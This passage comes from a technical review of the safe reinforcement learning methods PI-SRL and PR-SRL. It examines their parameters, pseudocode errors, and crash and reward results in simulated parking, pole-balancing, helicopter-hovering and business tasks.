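4. If the trial's return is no more than a margin Θ (the *update threshold*) below the best so far, update the case base from this trial. Otherwise discard the trial.

In an update, the unknown states become new cases with the baseline's actions. For each known state, the program calculates the *temporal-difference error*,

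$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. It measures how much better the step turned out than the case base had predicted. The noisy action replaces the stored one only if δ is positive, and the stored value then rises by a fraction of δ. Finally, the program deletes little-used cases if the case base has grown too large.

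For example, suppose a case has a value of 5.0 and its stored action normally leads to a state worth 5.1. With a step cost of 0.1 and no discounting, δ is 0. If a slightly different steering angle leads to a state worth 5.2, δ is 0.1 and the new angle replaces the old one. Since σ is small, each replacement changes the policy only slightly.

A positive δ can also be due to luck. The noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the penalty for a step, so an action no better than the old one may have about an even chance of replacing it. The value of the case then goes up, and later, worse results don't lower it because the program ignores negative errors. García and Fernández describe this kind of update as risk-seeking, which is surprising for a safe algorithm.

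The rule that discards poor trials is meant to keep bad experience out of the case base, but reward noise also affects which trials it discards. If the noise is independent at each step, it gives the return over 40 steps a standard deviation of about 0.6, while Θ is only 0.24 when the best return is 4.75. A lucky trial can therefore set a best return so high that the rule discards many equally good trials.

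Trials that end in a collision have negative returns, so the program always discards them. This protects the case base, but it also prevents PI-SRL from learning from collisions. The actions and values that led the car into the wall stay unchanged, so the car may repeat the mistake on the next trial.

Anyone who implements the algorithm has to correct the starting value of the best return, which is 0 in the printed pseudocode. This is harmless for parking, because successful trials have positive returns. In a task such as hovering, where every return is negative, no trial could come close enough to 0, so the program would never update anything. PI-SRL did improve in García and Fernández's hovering experiments, so the program they ran presumably differed from the printed one. Starting from minus infinity would allow updates, but the program would then accept the first trial even if it ended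 in a crash. The average return of the copied policy is a better starting value, and the program can measure it while estimating the values of the cases.

The margin has the same sign problem. Five per cent of a negative return is negative, so subtracting it would set the cut-off above the best return so far. García and Fernández's hovering example instead uses five per cent of the return's absolute value, so a best return of −13,940.1 gives a cut-off of about −14,637.

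### Setting the four parameters

García and Fernández give a rule of thumb for each of the algorithm's parameters:

| Parameter | Rule | Value for parking |
|---|---|---|
| θ, the radius within which a state counts as known | The average distance between consecutive states when the baseline drives | 0.01 |
| η, the largest number of cases | An estimate of how many cases a good copy needs | 207 |
| Θ, the update threshold | 5 per cent of the best return so far | 0.24 for a best return of 4.75 |
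| σ, the exploration noise | Start at 0.0000009 and raise it until the policy is accurate or the damage is high | 0.09 gave the most reward |

The value of θ cannot be in the same units as the motion equations. The car moves half a metre at every step, so the average distance between consecutive states must be at least 0.5 in those units. A radius of 0.01 would also make nearly every state unknown, since the steering noise alone typically changes the heading by about 0.02 radians per step. García and Fernández must have rescaled the states before measuring distances, though they don't explain how. If θ represents one step of movement, a rescaled distance of 1 is roughly 50 metres.

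The scaling matters because the distance formula adds metres to radians. Without it, being half a metre to one side counts as much as heading 29 degrees off course. García and Fernández acknowledge that straight-line distance works poorly for many problems and that a program could learn a better measure from data. They used only tasks where other researchers had already used straight-line distance successfully.

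To set η, they compare several runs of the baseline. For each step $i$ of the first run, they find the largest distance between the state at that step and the state at the same step of any other run. With $n$ steps in a run, the rule is

$$\eta=n+\sum_i\left\lfloor\frac{\max_j d(s_{0i},s_{ji})}{\theta}\right\rfloor,$$

where $s_{0i}$ is the $i$-th state of the first run, $s_{ji}$ is the $i$-th state of run $j$, and the brackets mean rounding down. If every run follows the same path, the sum is 0 and one case per step is enough. If a run has 50 steps and the states at each step spread out by a little over 3θ, the rule gives 50 + 150 = 200 cases, close to the 207 used for parking.

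This is a rough estimate. The formula counts how many intervals of width θ fit along a line, but the states can spread out in as many directions as the state has numbers, and filling a volume takes far more cases than filling a line. If η is too small, the program will keep deleting cases that it needs and will keep asking the baseline for help. (The printed pseudocode also has a subtraction the wrong way round, so that the number of cases to delete comes out negative.)

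### Rewards and collisions

García and Fernández ran 500 trials at each noise level and averaged the results over ten runs. At 4.75 points per trial, the baseline would earn about 2,375 points in 500 trials. With σ at 0.09, PI-SRL earned 3,053, or about 6.1 per trial, the highest total of any method they tested. This setting caused the 78.8 collisions mentioned earlier. The very small noise level, 0.0009, caused no collisions but brought little or no gain over the baseline. The excessive level was 0.9. The evolutionary method that won the 2009 helicopter competition eventually parked about as well as PI-SRL but had more collisions.

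The noise already in the task helps explain this pattern. Every steering action had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, which the program could not observe. Exploration noise of 0.0009 is more than a hundred times smaller, so these disturbances hide its effect on a trial. At 0.09, the exploration noise is about as large as the disturbances, and the program has a fair chance of telling a better action from a worse one.

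The paper labels its risk levels inconsistently, so it is unclear which setting, if any, improves on the baseline without collisions. In one place, García and Fernández call 0.0009 a low level of risk and describe its performance as constant and close to the baseline's. In another, they call the same value medium and credit it with a slight improvement, but elsewhere the medium level is 0.009. The slight improvement may therefore belong to 0.009, so anyone repeating the experiment should test both values.

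The average of 6.1 points per trial is also hard to reconcile with the published rewards. The start is 20.8 metres from the centre of the garage in a straight line. Even if the car can stop about a metre short, it needs around 40 steps, which lowers its total by about 4 points. The reward for parking is at most 10, so a perfect trial should earn about 6. The average includes 78.8 collisions, so the successful trials would have to earn at least 7.4 each to bring it up to 6.1. The simulated car may have received the parking reward more than once, or the constants may have differed from those published. The comparison between noise levels is probably still valid, as long as all the runs used the same simulator.

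Taken at face value, the totals put PI-SRL 678 points ahead of the baseline, with 78.8 collisions, or 8.6 points gained per collision. The simulator deducted 1 point for each collision. If it had deducted more than 9.6, the baseline would have scored higher over the 500 trials. A larger penalty would not have reduced the collisions, because PI-SRL discards the trials in which they occur. An owner who considers a collision worse than losing one perfect parking, worth 10 points, would have done better to keep using the baseline for those 500 trials.

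That comparison is somewhat unfair to PI-SRL, since the exploration noise stayed on throughout. An owner could switch the noise off once the car had learned a good route, which would presumably make collisions rarer. García and Fernández don't report a collision count for the final policy without noise.

### A shorter route below the obstacle

Maps of the known states in a run with σ at 0.09 show where the extra reward came from. At the start, the known states lay along the baseline's long route above the obstacle. By trial 50, the car still went above the obstacle but passed closer to it. By trial 100, the case base also contained a shorter route below the obstacle. By trial 200, only the lower route was left, because the car had stopped using the upper one and the program had deleted the cases along it.

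Small changes in steering can't gradually move a path from one side of an obstacle to the other. At some point the car must have strayed towards the lower side and entered unknown states, where PI-SRL uses the baseline to steer. Exploration noise could improve the lower route only after those states had been added to the case base. Finding that route therefore depended on a baseline that could steer sensibly from places it did not normally visit, which is the most demanding assumption García and Fernández make about it.

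Deleting the upper route does little harm to safety, because a car that strays back there is in an unknown state and the baseline takes over. García and Fernández worry that deletion may remove rare but valuable experience, such as a good action for an unusual state.

García and Fernández point out that in this task, unlike in pole-balancing and hovering, the known states may have to move closer to the error states because the better policies are there. Some of the collisions at σ = 0.09 may have happened because the new routes left less room for error, and others because the noise was large, but the published totals don't separate the two causes.

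### Collisions without exploration

In another experiment, García and Fernández set σ to 0, which turned off exploration, and raised the steering noise from 0.1 to 0.3. The copied policy, which had never hit anything, now collided continually.

Its returns also improved a little. The stronger disturbances pushed the car onto new paths, and when one of these paths led to a good enough return, the program stored the baseline's actions along it. But the program couldn't improve on those actions, since with σ at 0 every replacement was identical to the action it replaced. With even more noise in the steering, every trial ended in a collision.

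The parameter σ therefore controls only the risk that exploration adds. The copy did not collide with steering noise of 0.1, but on a real car, worn steering or a slippery floor could change that. García and Fernández write that PI-SRL is completely safe if only its first stage runs, but this can hold only while conditions stay as they were during copying. They do not report how often the baseline would collide under the stronger noise, so it is hard to tell whether the copying caused the collisions or whether no policy of this kind could have avoided them.

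### Familiar states beside a wall

PI-SRL's alarm measures unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to danger. The rule for θ makes the radius of a known region about as long as one step, or half a metre of driving. If a stored path passes 40 centimetres from the obstacle, a car that strays 40 centimetres from that path towards the obstacle will hit it while still within θ of a stored case. PI-SRL would treat the car's states as known and keep adding noise to the steering right up to the collision.

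García and Fernández assume that known states and error states never overlap, but the distance measure doesn't enforce this. They concede that the algorithm will often explore into error states if the edge of the known region is also the edge of the error region. In their conclusion, they suggest adding a way to detect known states that can lead directly to an error state. In a later paper, *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they argue that by the time a state counts as unknown, it may be too late for the baseline to prevent a crash.

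An unfamiliar state can also be harmless. The lower route was entirely unknown at first but turned out to be better. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for robots, raises a similar objection to detectors that treat any departure from past successes as a failure, since a robot may be doing a new task well even if it looks unfamiliar.

Recent measurements suggest that unfamiliarity predicts failure only moderately well. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) compared failure detectors for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The best of the five unfamiliarity-based detectors used the distance to the nearest stored examples, as PI-SRL does. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful ones, was 0.758 on tasks it had seen before and 0.639 on new tasks,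 compared with 0.5 for guessing. However, Park and colleagues measured distances between the model's internal signals, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well distances between physical states would predict failure.

One remedy is to estimate danger separately from unfamiliarity. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) argues that unfamiliarity alone is not enough to decide when to ask for help, because many tasks have bottlenecks, familiar moments that leave little room for error, such as moving a fork close to a person's mouth. The robot calls for human help if a state is unfamiliar or if its estimated chance of completing the task from there is too low. It learns this estimate from earlier attempts, and Hoque and colleagues trust the estimate only in states similar to those in its training data. In a parking task, such a check could in principle make the car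 call for help beside a wall even on a familiar route.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, reversed PI-SRL's test. They store the states in which a robot failed or a human observer stopped it for being unsafe, and raise the alarm when the robot comes too close to one of them. They set the distance with a statistical procedure that limits the expected share of unsafe runs without an alarm to a level the user chooses. The method can work with as few as about 25 recorded failures. In experiments with quadcopters, small helicopters with four rotors, they used the alarm to switch to a more cautious mode of flight.

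This method does measure danger, but somebody has to collect the failures first, in a simulator or with an observer who stops the robot in time. Its guarantee applies to the policy that produced those failures, and a learner that keeps changing its policy, as PI-SRL does, may start to fail in new places.

### The cost of finding the right amount of noise

The rule for σ is to start with very little noise and increase it until the policy is accurate or the damage is high. In a simulator this just takes time, but on a real car the only way to find out that σ is too high would be to have collisions.

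The published noise levels for parking increase by factors of ten. An owner who stopped at the first sign of damage would probably not stay at 0.09 for long, and the lower levels bring slight improvement at best. Getting the most reward would mean accepting about 79 collisions at 0.09, then even more at 0.9 to learn that 0.09 was the better setting. García and Fernández could compare the noise levels only because their collisions were simulated.

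Even a cautious search can settle on an unsafe noise level. If an owner runs 50 trials at one level and sees no collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The rate can also change while σ stays the same, because the car is learning new routes. A noise level that was harmless on the long way round may be too high for a route that passes close to the obstacle.

Experience with one task is little help in choosing σ for another, partly because σ is in the units of the action. The σ that best balanced reward and damage ranged from 0.00009 for pole-balancing to 90 for the business simulation. García and Fernández defend the rule by arguing that nobody can avoid every accident while exploring a machine whose behaviour is not fully known, and that σ at least lets the user choose how much risk to take. But the user may not know what collision rate a given σ will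 produce.

García and Fernández propose that a future version adjust σ automatically, raising it while the known states are far from the error states and lowering it as they get closer. This would spare the owner much of the search, but the program would need to know where the error states are, and García and Fernández designed their risk function to work without that knowledge.

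## Pole-balancing and helicopter hovering with the same algorithm

In the parking task, the better routes took the car closer to the obstacle. García and Fernández also tested PI-SRL on balancing a pole on a cart and hovering a helicopter. In both of these tasks, the reward is highest in the middle of the safe region, so a learner that improves should also move away from danger.

### A rival that has to crash to learn

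PI-SRL treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, while one of the methods García and Fernández compared it with estimates danger directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, Geibel had sought good policies whose probability of entering a fatal state stays below a user-chosen limit. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) extended this approach in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* and used it to control a simulated feed tank.

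For each state $s$, their learner estimates $V(s)$, the expected return from there, and $\rho(s)$, the probability of ending in an error state. It then looks for a policy that maximises

$$\xi V(s)-\rho(s),$$

where the weight $\xi$ is zero or more. At $\xi=0$ only the risk counts. The learner starts there and raises $\xi$, which gives the return more influence, while trying to keep the risk below the user's limit.

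This is close to an ordinary penalty for crashing. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the machine enters an error state at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, so that $\rho$ is the expected sum of the $c_t$. If the designer discounts the $c_t$ in the same way as the rewards, then

$$\xi V-\rho=\xi\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t-\frac{c_t}{\xi}\Big)\Big],$$

and maximising it amounts to deducting $1/\xi$ points for a crash. A weight of 0.1, for example, means a penalty of 10 points. Geibel left the risk undiscounted, so that a late crash counts as much as an early one. Keeping $\rho$ separate has another advantage, because the learner can compare it with the limit and adjust the weight. The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

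The drawback is that the learner needs crashes to estimate $\rho$. In the simplest version, it adjusts its estimate after each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\rho(s)\leftarrow\rho(s)+\alpha\,\big[c+\rho(s')-\rho(s)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. If every estimate starts at 0 and nothing has crashed yet, the bracket is always 0 and the estimates never change. The first crash raises the estimate only for the state just before it. The warning then spreads backwards through earlier states on later visits, but a helicopter may be beyond rescue many steps before it crosses a crash limit.

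Geibel and Wysotzki had used their method only with a finite list of actions, so García and Fernández had to adapt it. The adapted version stored the estimates in a case base, explored with random noise, and started from the same copied policy as PI-SRL. García and Fernández also tested three fixed weights in each task, whereas the original method adjusts the weight as it learns, so their results may understate how well the original performs.

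### Pole-balancing

In this task a pole stands on a cart, and the policy pushes the cart along a track to keep the pole upright. The state has four numbers: the pole's angle, the speed at which the angle is changing, the cart's position and the cart's speed. The action is the force on the cart. A trial lasts 10,000 steps, but it ends early, as a failure, if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart is more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track. The reward at each step is

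$$r=1-\frac{\hat\phi+\hat x}{2},$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the pole's lean and $\hat x$ the cart's distance from the centre, each scaled to between 0 and 1. A perfect trial therefore earns 10,000 points. The formula has no separate penalty for a failure, which costs only the points that the remaining steps would have earned.

The hand-made baseline controller averages 9,292 points. PI-SRL copied it in 45 to 50 trials without a failure, and the resulting policy averages 9,230. A copy made by storing the baseline's actions failed in most trials but still averaged 8,055. Since a step earns at most about 1 point, its trials must have lasted more than 8,000 steps on average. The pole usually fell late, which is consistent with small copying errors that take time to build up.

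When PI-SRL began to explore, more noise brought higher returns and more failures, up to a point. The total reward was highest when σ was 0.00009 and fell when σ was ten times larger. The best σ was again just below the random error that García and Fernández built into the actions, which had a standard deviation of 0.0001 here and 0.1 in parking. It may therefore be sensible to measure the noise already present in a machine's actions before choosing σ. But this pattern comes from two simulated tasks, and the published σ values are a factor of ten apart.

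Exploration noise of this size increases the total random error in each action by only about a third, so it alone may not explain all the failures. Some probably came from the replacements in the case base, which permanently change the stored actions and can add up over thousands of trials.

With σ at 0.00009, there were 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the last 8,000, so the failure rate fell by more than half. García and Fernández give these as 52 and 48 per cent of the total, which makes the improvement look smaller than it was because the later period is twice as long.

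The counts probably cover two runs. García and Fernández attribute them to "learning processes", in the plural, and plot two runs for each noise level. If the counts do cover two runs, about 1.6 per cent of the early trials and about 0.7 per cent of the later ones failed. If they come from a single run, both percentages double, but the relative fall is the same.

García and Fernández explain the fall in failures by mapping the known states, which moved closer to the upright, centred position. PI-SRL keeps the noisy actions that lead to better results, which in this task means less lean and less distance from the centre. As the pole swings less, the program stops using its cases for large angles and eventually deletes them. At the start, some known states were so close to the failure limits that a slightly wrong push could end the trial. Ending it from the middle of the safe region takes a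 much larger mistake or a series of them.

It was hard to tell from the baseline's average score that some of its states were so close to the limits. It earned about 0.93 points per step, so the two scaled deviations averaged only 0.07. If a scaled deviation of 1 corresponds to the failure limit, the pole typically leaned less than a degree and the cart was about 17 centimetres off centre. To judge how much room there is for exploration, an owner would have to look at the most extreme states the baseline visits.

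PI-SRL's 5 per cent margin for discarding poor trials also protects the case base less well here than in parking. If the best trial earned 9,300 points, a trial in which the pole fell 400 steps before the end would still be within the margin, and PI-SRL could store some of the actions that led to the fall.

The evolutionary method from the 2009 helicopter competition had the most failures in this task. The risk-sensitive method with $\xi$ at 0 took about 6,000 trials to learn its risk estimates, after which it failed less often but had considerably worse returns. PI-SRL with almost no noise (σ = 0.0000009) matched or beat the risk-sensitive method on both reward and failures, whether $\xi$ was 0 or 0.1.

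### Helicopter hovering

In the hovering task, PI-SRL's copy of the organisers' controller never crashed but performed slightly worse than the original, with an average return of −85,130 compared with −78,036. The copy needed at most 49,735 cases, whereas simply storing every case had not produced a safe copy even with 600,000.

García and Fernández report the returns during learning as totals over 5,000 flights, averaged over ten runs. The totals were −180.1 million for PI-SRL with medium noise, −75.7 million with high noise, and −71.3 million for the evolutionary method. Dividing by 5,000 puts them on the same scale as the baseline:

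| | Average return per flight | Change in penalty from the baseline | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −78,036 | | none |
| Copy of the baseline | −85,130 | 9 per cent more | none |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.0009 | −36,020 | 54 per cent less | none |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.009 | −15,140 | 81 per cent less | some |
| Evolutionary method | −14,260 | 82 per cent less | significantly more |

They call the crash-free setting's performance quite weak, and it did lose more than twice as many points per flight as the high-noise setting. But it would still be a substantial improvement for an owner who has only the baseline, because PI-SRL removed over half of the baseline's penalty without a crash. It closed roughly two thirds of the gap between the baseline and a near-optimal policy, which scores about −13,940. The average of −36,020 also includes the early flights, when the learner had hardly improved, so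 the final policy was probably better than that.

The evolutionary method had the highest return even though it crashed more often than PI-SRL. The penalty for crashing seems to have been small in these experiments. One policy that García and Fernández tested crashed on nearly every flight but still averaged −108,548. In the competition, an immediate crash lost about 10 million points, or nearly 1,700 for each of the 6,000 remaining steps. To average −108,548 under that rule, the policy would typically have had to stay in the air until about the last 65 steps, so a milder penalty is more likely. The evolutionary method's lead over PI-SRL was 4.4 million points over 5,000 flights, so under the competition's rules a single extra crash in the first half of a flight would have eliminated it.

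All the evolutionary method's crashes came early in learning, whereas PI-SRL's came later. Stopping the learning once the helicopter hovers well enough may prevent these late crashes. However, the timing of PI-SRL's crashes doesn't fit the explanation from pole-balancing very well. In hovering, the known states were far from the crash limits from the beginning, and by flight 4,000 they had gathered around the target. If only the distance from the limits mattered, crashes should have become rarer. Thousands of small replacements may eventually add up to a policy that responds badly to an unusual gust, but this is a guess.

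### Starting from a bad policy

All the PI-SRL results above began with a copy that did not crash. García and Fernández also tried three other starting case bases in the hovering task, all with σ at 0.009:

| Starting policy | Average return at the start | Crashes at the start | Result of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | −13,940 | none | slight improvement |
| Poor | −91,724 | occasional | near-optimal policy, with more crashes on the way |
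| Very poor | −108,548 | on nearly every flight | some improvement, but a worse final policy and more crashes |

From both bad starts, crashes were most frequent at first and became rarer as the known states moved away from the crash limits. García and Fernández suggest that the very poor start trapped the learner in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. The rule for discarding poor flights may have contributed. If nearly every flight crashes, even the best so far may be a crash, and the program then learns from other crashed flights. The poor policy crashed only occasionally, so a crash-free flight could soon raise the standard for keeping later flights.

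In these runs, only the starting case base was bad. In their 2019 paper, García and Fernández also used the bad policies as the baseline, which PI-SRL relies on for help in unknown states. PI-SRL still learned a near-optimal policy with the poor baseline, but did far worse with the very poor one. A baseline that crashes occasionally can therefore be good enough for learning in a simulator, but it would be a bad starting point on a real helicopter, however good the final policy was.

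### How much a clean record proves

With σ at 0.0009, PI-SRL completed ten runs of 5,000 flights without a crash. That is 50,000 flights, or more than 8,000 hours of simulated flying. The true chance of a crash may still be above zero, but the record puts a limit on it. If every flight has the same probability $p$ of crashing and the flights are independent, the chance of seeing no crashes in $n$ flights is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

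$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 50,000 flights, the bound is 0.006 per cent, or one crash in about 17,000 flights.

For someone with a single helicopter, the risk of a crash per run is more useful than the risk per flight. Repeating the experiment takes 5,000 flights, so at one crash in 17,000 flights, about 26 per cent of runs would include at least one crash. Counting whole runs gives the same answer, since ten clean runs out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent per run.

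The bound for a single flight is also too optimistic, because flights within a run are not independent. They share a case base that changes only gradually, so a run may crash repeatedly if a bad action enters its case base, while another run never crashes. Suppose a quarter of runs go wrong in this way, and 1 per cent of their flights crash. The overall crash rate is then 0.25 per cent, about 40 times the bound from the rule of three, but ten runs in a row would still be clean about 6 per cent of the time.

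The choice of σ makes the record look even better. García and Fernández tried several noise levels, and 0.0009 was the highest published one without a crash. A setting chosen this way may have avoided crashes only by luck. Even if flights were independent, showing that a single setting crashes less than once in 1,000 flights would take about 3,000 crash-free flights, or 500 hours in the air.

The bound also applies only to this simulator and its winds. The hybrid method's backup policy had no failures in practice before it failed in the 2009 competition. García and Fernández themselves concluded in 2019 that PI-SRL cannot completely avoid failures in tasks where that is strictly necessary.

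### Where the better policies lie

The setting with the highest reward caused collisions in about 16 per cent of parking trials and failures in 1 or 2 per cent of pole-balancing trials. García and Fernández describe the number of crashes in hovering as low. They attribute the differences to the distance between the known states and the error states. In parking, PI-SRL had to move towards the obstacle to do better. In pole-balancing, it started close to the limits in places but improved by moving away from them. In hovering, it started far from the limits and did not need to approach them.

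This explanation is reasonable, but the three tasks also differ in noise, length and amount of exploration, so comparing them does not test it in isolation. The hovering runs with bad starting policies are better evidence because the task and σ stayed the same. The poor and very poor policies started close to the crash limits, and PI-SRL crashed more often with them than with the safe copy.

The fourth task, a business simulator, provides little evidence about distance from danger, because its states have too many dimensions for García and Fernández to map. The policy sets 10 quantities, such as price and advertising, in each of 52 rounds against five hand-written competitors. The company goes bankrupt if it loses more than 10 per cent of its net assets. The baseline earned an average of €5.24 million per episode and the copy €4.02 million. PI-SRL then outperformed both rival methods with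 few bankruptcies. Lower noise levels caused no bankruptcies but brought weak profits. Storing the baseline's decisions also produced a safe copy, which earned €3.98 million. This simple method worked in the two short tasks and failed in the two that last thousands of steps.

Before any exploration, an owner can compare the baseline's most extreme recorded states with the machine's limits, and can consider whether seeking a higher reward would move the machine towards those limits. In hovering, the reward increases as the helicopter gets closer to a target in the middle of the safe region, so seeking reward moves it away from a crash. A helicopter racing around a course would earn more by flying faster and banking harder, which would bring it closer to its limits. PI-SRL's good record in hovering would therefore be of little use in predicting how often it would crash in a race.

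## Asking the baseline for help before danger is reached

García and Fernández came to see the sudden handover in PI-SRL as a fault, because a helicopter entering an unknown state may already be drifting so fast that the baseline's help "only postpones the inevitable". In 2019 they proposed a successor, PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which starts asking for help while the machine is still near known states. Early in learning, the baseline should also give better advice there, because it normally visits those states.

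### A probability in place of a switch

PI-SRL's risk function jumps from 0 to 1 at the distance θ from the nearest stored state. PR-SRL replaces the jump with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises towards 1. If $d$ is the distance from the current state to the nearest stored one, the intended formula is

$$\varrho(s)=1-\frac{1}{1+e^{\frac{k}{\theta}\left(d+\frac{\theta}{k}-\theta\right)}}.$$

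At every step, the program takes the baseline's action with probability $\varrho(s)$. Otherwise it takes the nearest stored action plus random noise, as PI-SRL does.

The parameter $k$ sets how steep the curve is. A high $k$ makes it almost as abrupt as PI-SRL's switch. With a low $k$, the curve is flatter and the learner often asks for help well inside the known region, but it is also more likely to explore outside that region, where exploration is most dangerous. García and Fernández therefore shift the curve left by θ/k, so that the probability of asking reaches 50 per cent before the edge of the known region.

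The exponent simplifies to $k(d/\theta-1)+1$. At the edge, where $d=\theta$, it equals 1 for any $k$, so the learner always asks for help there with a probability of 73 per cent. The other probabilities depend on $k$:

| Distance to the nearest stored state | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 0.7% | 0.002% |
| θ/2 | 62% | 38% | 12% | 0.7% |
| θ | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
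| 1.5 θ | 82% | 92% | 98% | 99.9% |

When $k$ is 1, the learner relies on the baseline for help half the time even when the machine's state exactly matches a stored one, so it can never become independent, however much it learns.

The published formula has a minus sign in front of θ/k where it should have a plus, which moves the curve to the right instead of the left. With the hovering task's θ of 0.3, a k of 6 and a distance of 0.3, the intended exponent is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which gives a 0.73 probability of asking the baseline for help. The printed sign makes the exponent −1 and the probability 0.27. A program that used the printed formula would therefore explore at nearly three out of four steps at the edge of the known region, compared with half the steps if the curve were not moved at all. The pseudocode contains the same error. García and Fernández's text describes a move to the left,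 and their measurements fit only that direction, so the program they ran was presumably correct.

The paper's main text calls $\varrho$ the probability that a state counts as unknown, which is more careful than the abstract's description of it as a way to identify the probability of ending in failure. A stored state right beside a crash limit has a $\varrho$ of 0.7 per cent when $k$ is 6, however dangerous it is. PR-SRL therefore shares PI-SRL's problem with familiar states beside a wall. Wendl and colleagues avoid this by basing the handover on predicted cost.

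The random choice between two policies comes from Policy Reuse. *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* (Fernández and Veloso, 2013) describes this method as a way to guide a learner with policies from similar earlier tasks. In the version that García and Fernández adapted, the probability of using the old policy falls during an episode. PR-SRL makes this probability depend on the state instead, so help remains available late in a flight.

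### Starting with nothing stored

PR-SRL also drops PI-SRL's first stage, in which the learner copies the baseline. It starts with an empty case base, so every state is unknown and the baseline controls the whole first episode. PR-SRL then stores the baseline's states and actions as cases, which it can explore around from the second episode on. It replaces actions and deletes cases by the same rules as PI-SRL.

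To test this change alone, García and Fernández ran PI-SRL in the hovering task with and without the copying stage. The version without it had lower returns at first, because the baseline was still doing most of the flying, but it caught up. Both versions had a similar number of crashes. García and Fernández list the empty case base as one reason PR-SRL starts more safely, but their comparison suggests that any reduction in crashes comes from the graded handover.

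PI-SRL's owner could inspect the copy before deciding whether to explore at all. PR-SRL loses this convenient stopping point because it leaves out the copying stage and starts exploring as soon as it has stored its first cases.

The printed pseudocode initializes the best return to the same faulty value as PI-SRL's pseudocode does. Replacing that value with minus infinity is safer here than in PI-SRL, because a safe baseline controls the entire first episode.

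A low $k$ can also make the learner keep overwriting its own progress with the baseline's actions. Whenever the baseline acts, the program treats the state as unknown and prepares a new case with the baseline's action, even if the state matches a stored one. If the flight scores well enough, the new case enters the case base, where it may become the nearest case for states in which the learner had already found a better action. With $k$ at 1, the baseline acts on at least half of the 6,000 steps in a full flight. This would produce around 3,000 new cases per flight, enough to fill a case base of 49,735 in about 17 accepted flights.

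### Fifty thousand flights without a crash

For the main hovering experiment, García and Fernández set the exploration noise σ to 0.009, the level at which PI-SRL had earned its highest return but also crashed. They ran PR-SRL ten times at each of four values of $k$, with 5,000 flights per run. It never crashed with $k$ at 1, 3 or 6, but sometimes did with $k$ at 12. Returns were lower with $k$ at 1 or 3, but with $k$ at 6 the return was similar to PI-SRL's highest. PI-SRL's best crash-free setting had lost more than twice as many points per flight as PR-SRL did with $k$ at 6.

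The failure-free record has the same limits as PI-SRL's, and García and Fernández recommend $k=6$ after seeing how all four values performed. In their conclusion, they write that the algorithm can avoid failures completely, but in the section on setting the parameters, they say that nobody can guarantee failure-free exploration in every case.

They also counted how often the baseline and the learner acted in known and unknown states. PI-SRL averaged 667 steps per flight in unknown states, and the baseline acted on all of them. With $k$ at 12 and no displacement, PR-SRL explored during 122 of its 717 steps in unknown states. Moving the curve to the left reduced this exploration to 47 steps, or under five seconds of a ten-minute flight. It also raised the number of steps on which the learner asked for help in known states from 483 to 739.

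Exploration in unknown states can't explain all the crashes, though García and Fernández consider it the main cause. PI-SRL never explores in unknown states and still crashed. PR-SRL without displacement did explore there, but with $k$ at 6 it crashed less often than PI-SRL. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the help the learner receives in known states.

It is less clear why this help works. The graded handover may work mainly by making hundreds of small corrections per flight, which stop the helicopter from drifting far. The argument about arriving too late suggests that the baseline also needs a little more time, but the handover may not provide much. The zone in which the probability rises is narrower than θ, the average distance between consecutive states when the baseline flies, so a helicopter moving directly away from its stored states could cross it in a tenth of a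 second.

Asking the baseline for help more often also reduces exploration, which alone could prevent some crashes. One way to test this would be to let the baseline control the same share of steps, chosen at random instead of by distance. If crashes fell just as much, the distance measure would be unnecessary. García and Fernández compared three shapes of risk function but did not run this test.

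### Choosing two parameters without crashing

An owner now has to choose $k$ as well as σ. García and Fernández suggest starting with σ at 0.0000009 and $k$ at 1, then raising $k$ in stages to 12. If the policy still isn't good enough, the owner multiplies σ by ten, returns $k$ to 1 and repeats the process. This increases the risk in smaller steps than raising σ alone.

The experiments skipped most of that search because PI-SRL's simulated crashes had already shown which σ gave the best return. An owner starting from the beginning would test four lower noise levels before reaching 0.009. With four values of $k$ at each level and 5,000 flights per setting, those tests would take 80,000 flights, or about a year and a half in the air. An owner could shorten the search by carrying the case base over from one setting to the next, or by abandoning settings early if they show no progress.

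The parameter $k$ should carry over from one machine to another better than σ does, because the formula depends only on $d/\theta$. This leaves $k$ without units, so a $k$ of 6 means the same thing whether the states are in metres or euros. Results from the business simulator give some support for this. Its θ was 100 instead of 0.3, but over ten runs of 100 episodes the pattern was the same as in hovering, with no bankruptcies at a $k$ of 1, 3 or 6, some at 12, and profits similar to PI-SRL's at 6. (García and Fernández give σ as 0.9 in one place and 90 in another. The second figure matches their earlier paper.) Two simulated tasks are still limited evidence for a default value.

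### More help from a worse baseline

An algorithm that asks for help more often might suffer more from a bad baseline. García and Fernández tested this in the hovering task with the two policies they had used for PI-SRL, a poor one that occasionally crashes and a very poor one that crashes constantly. They kept $k$ at 6.

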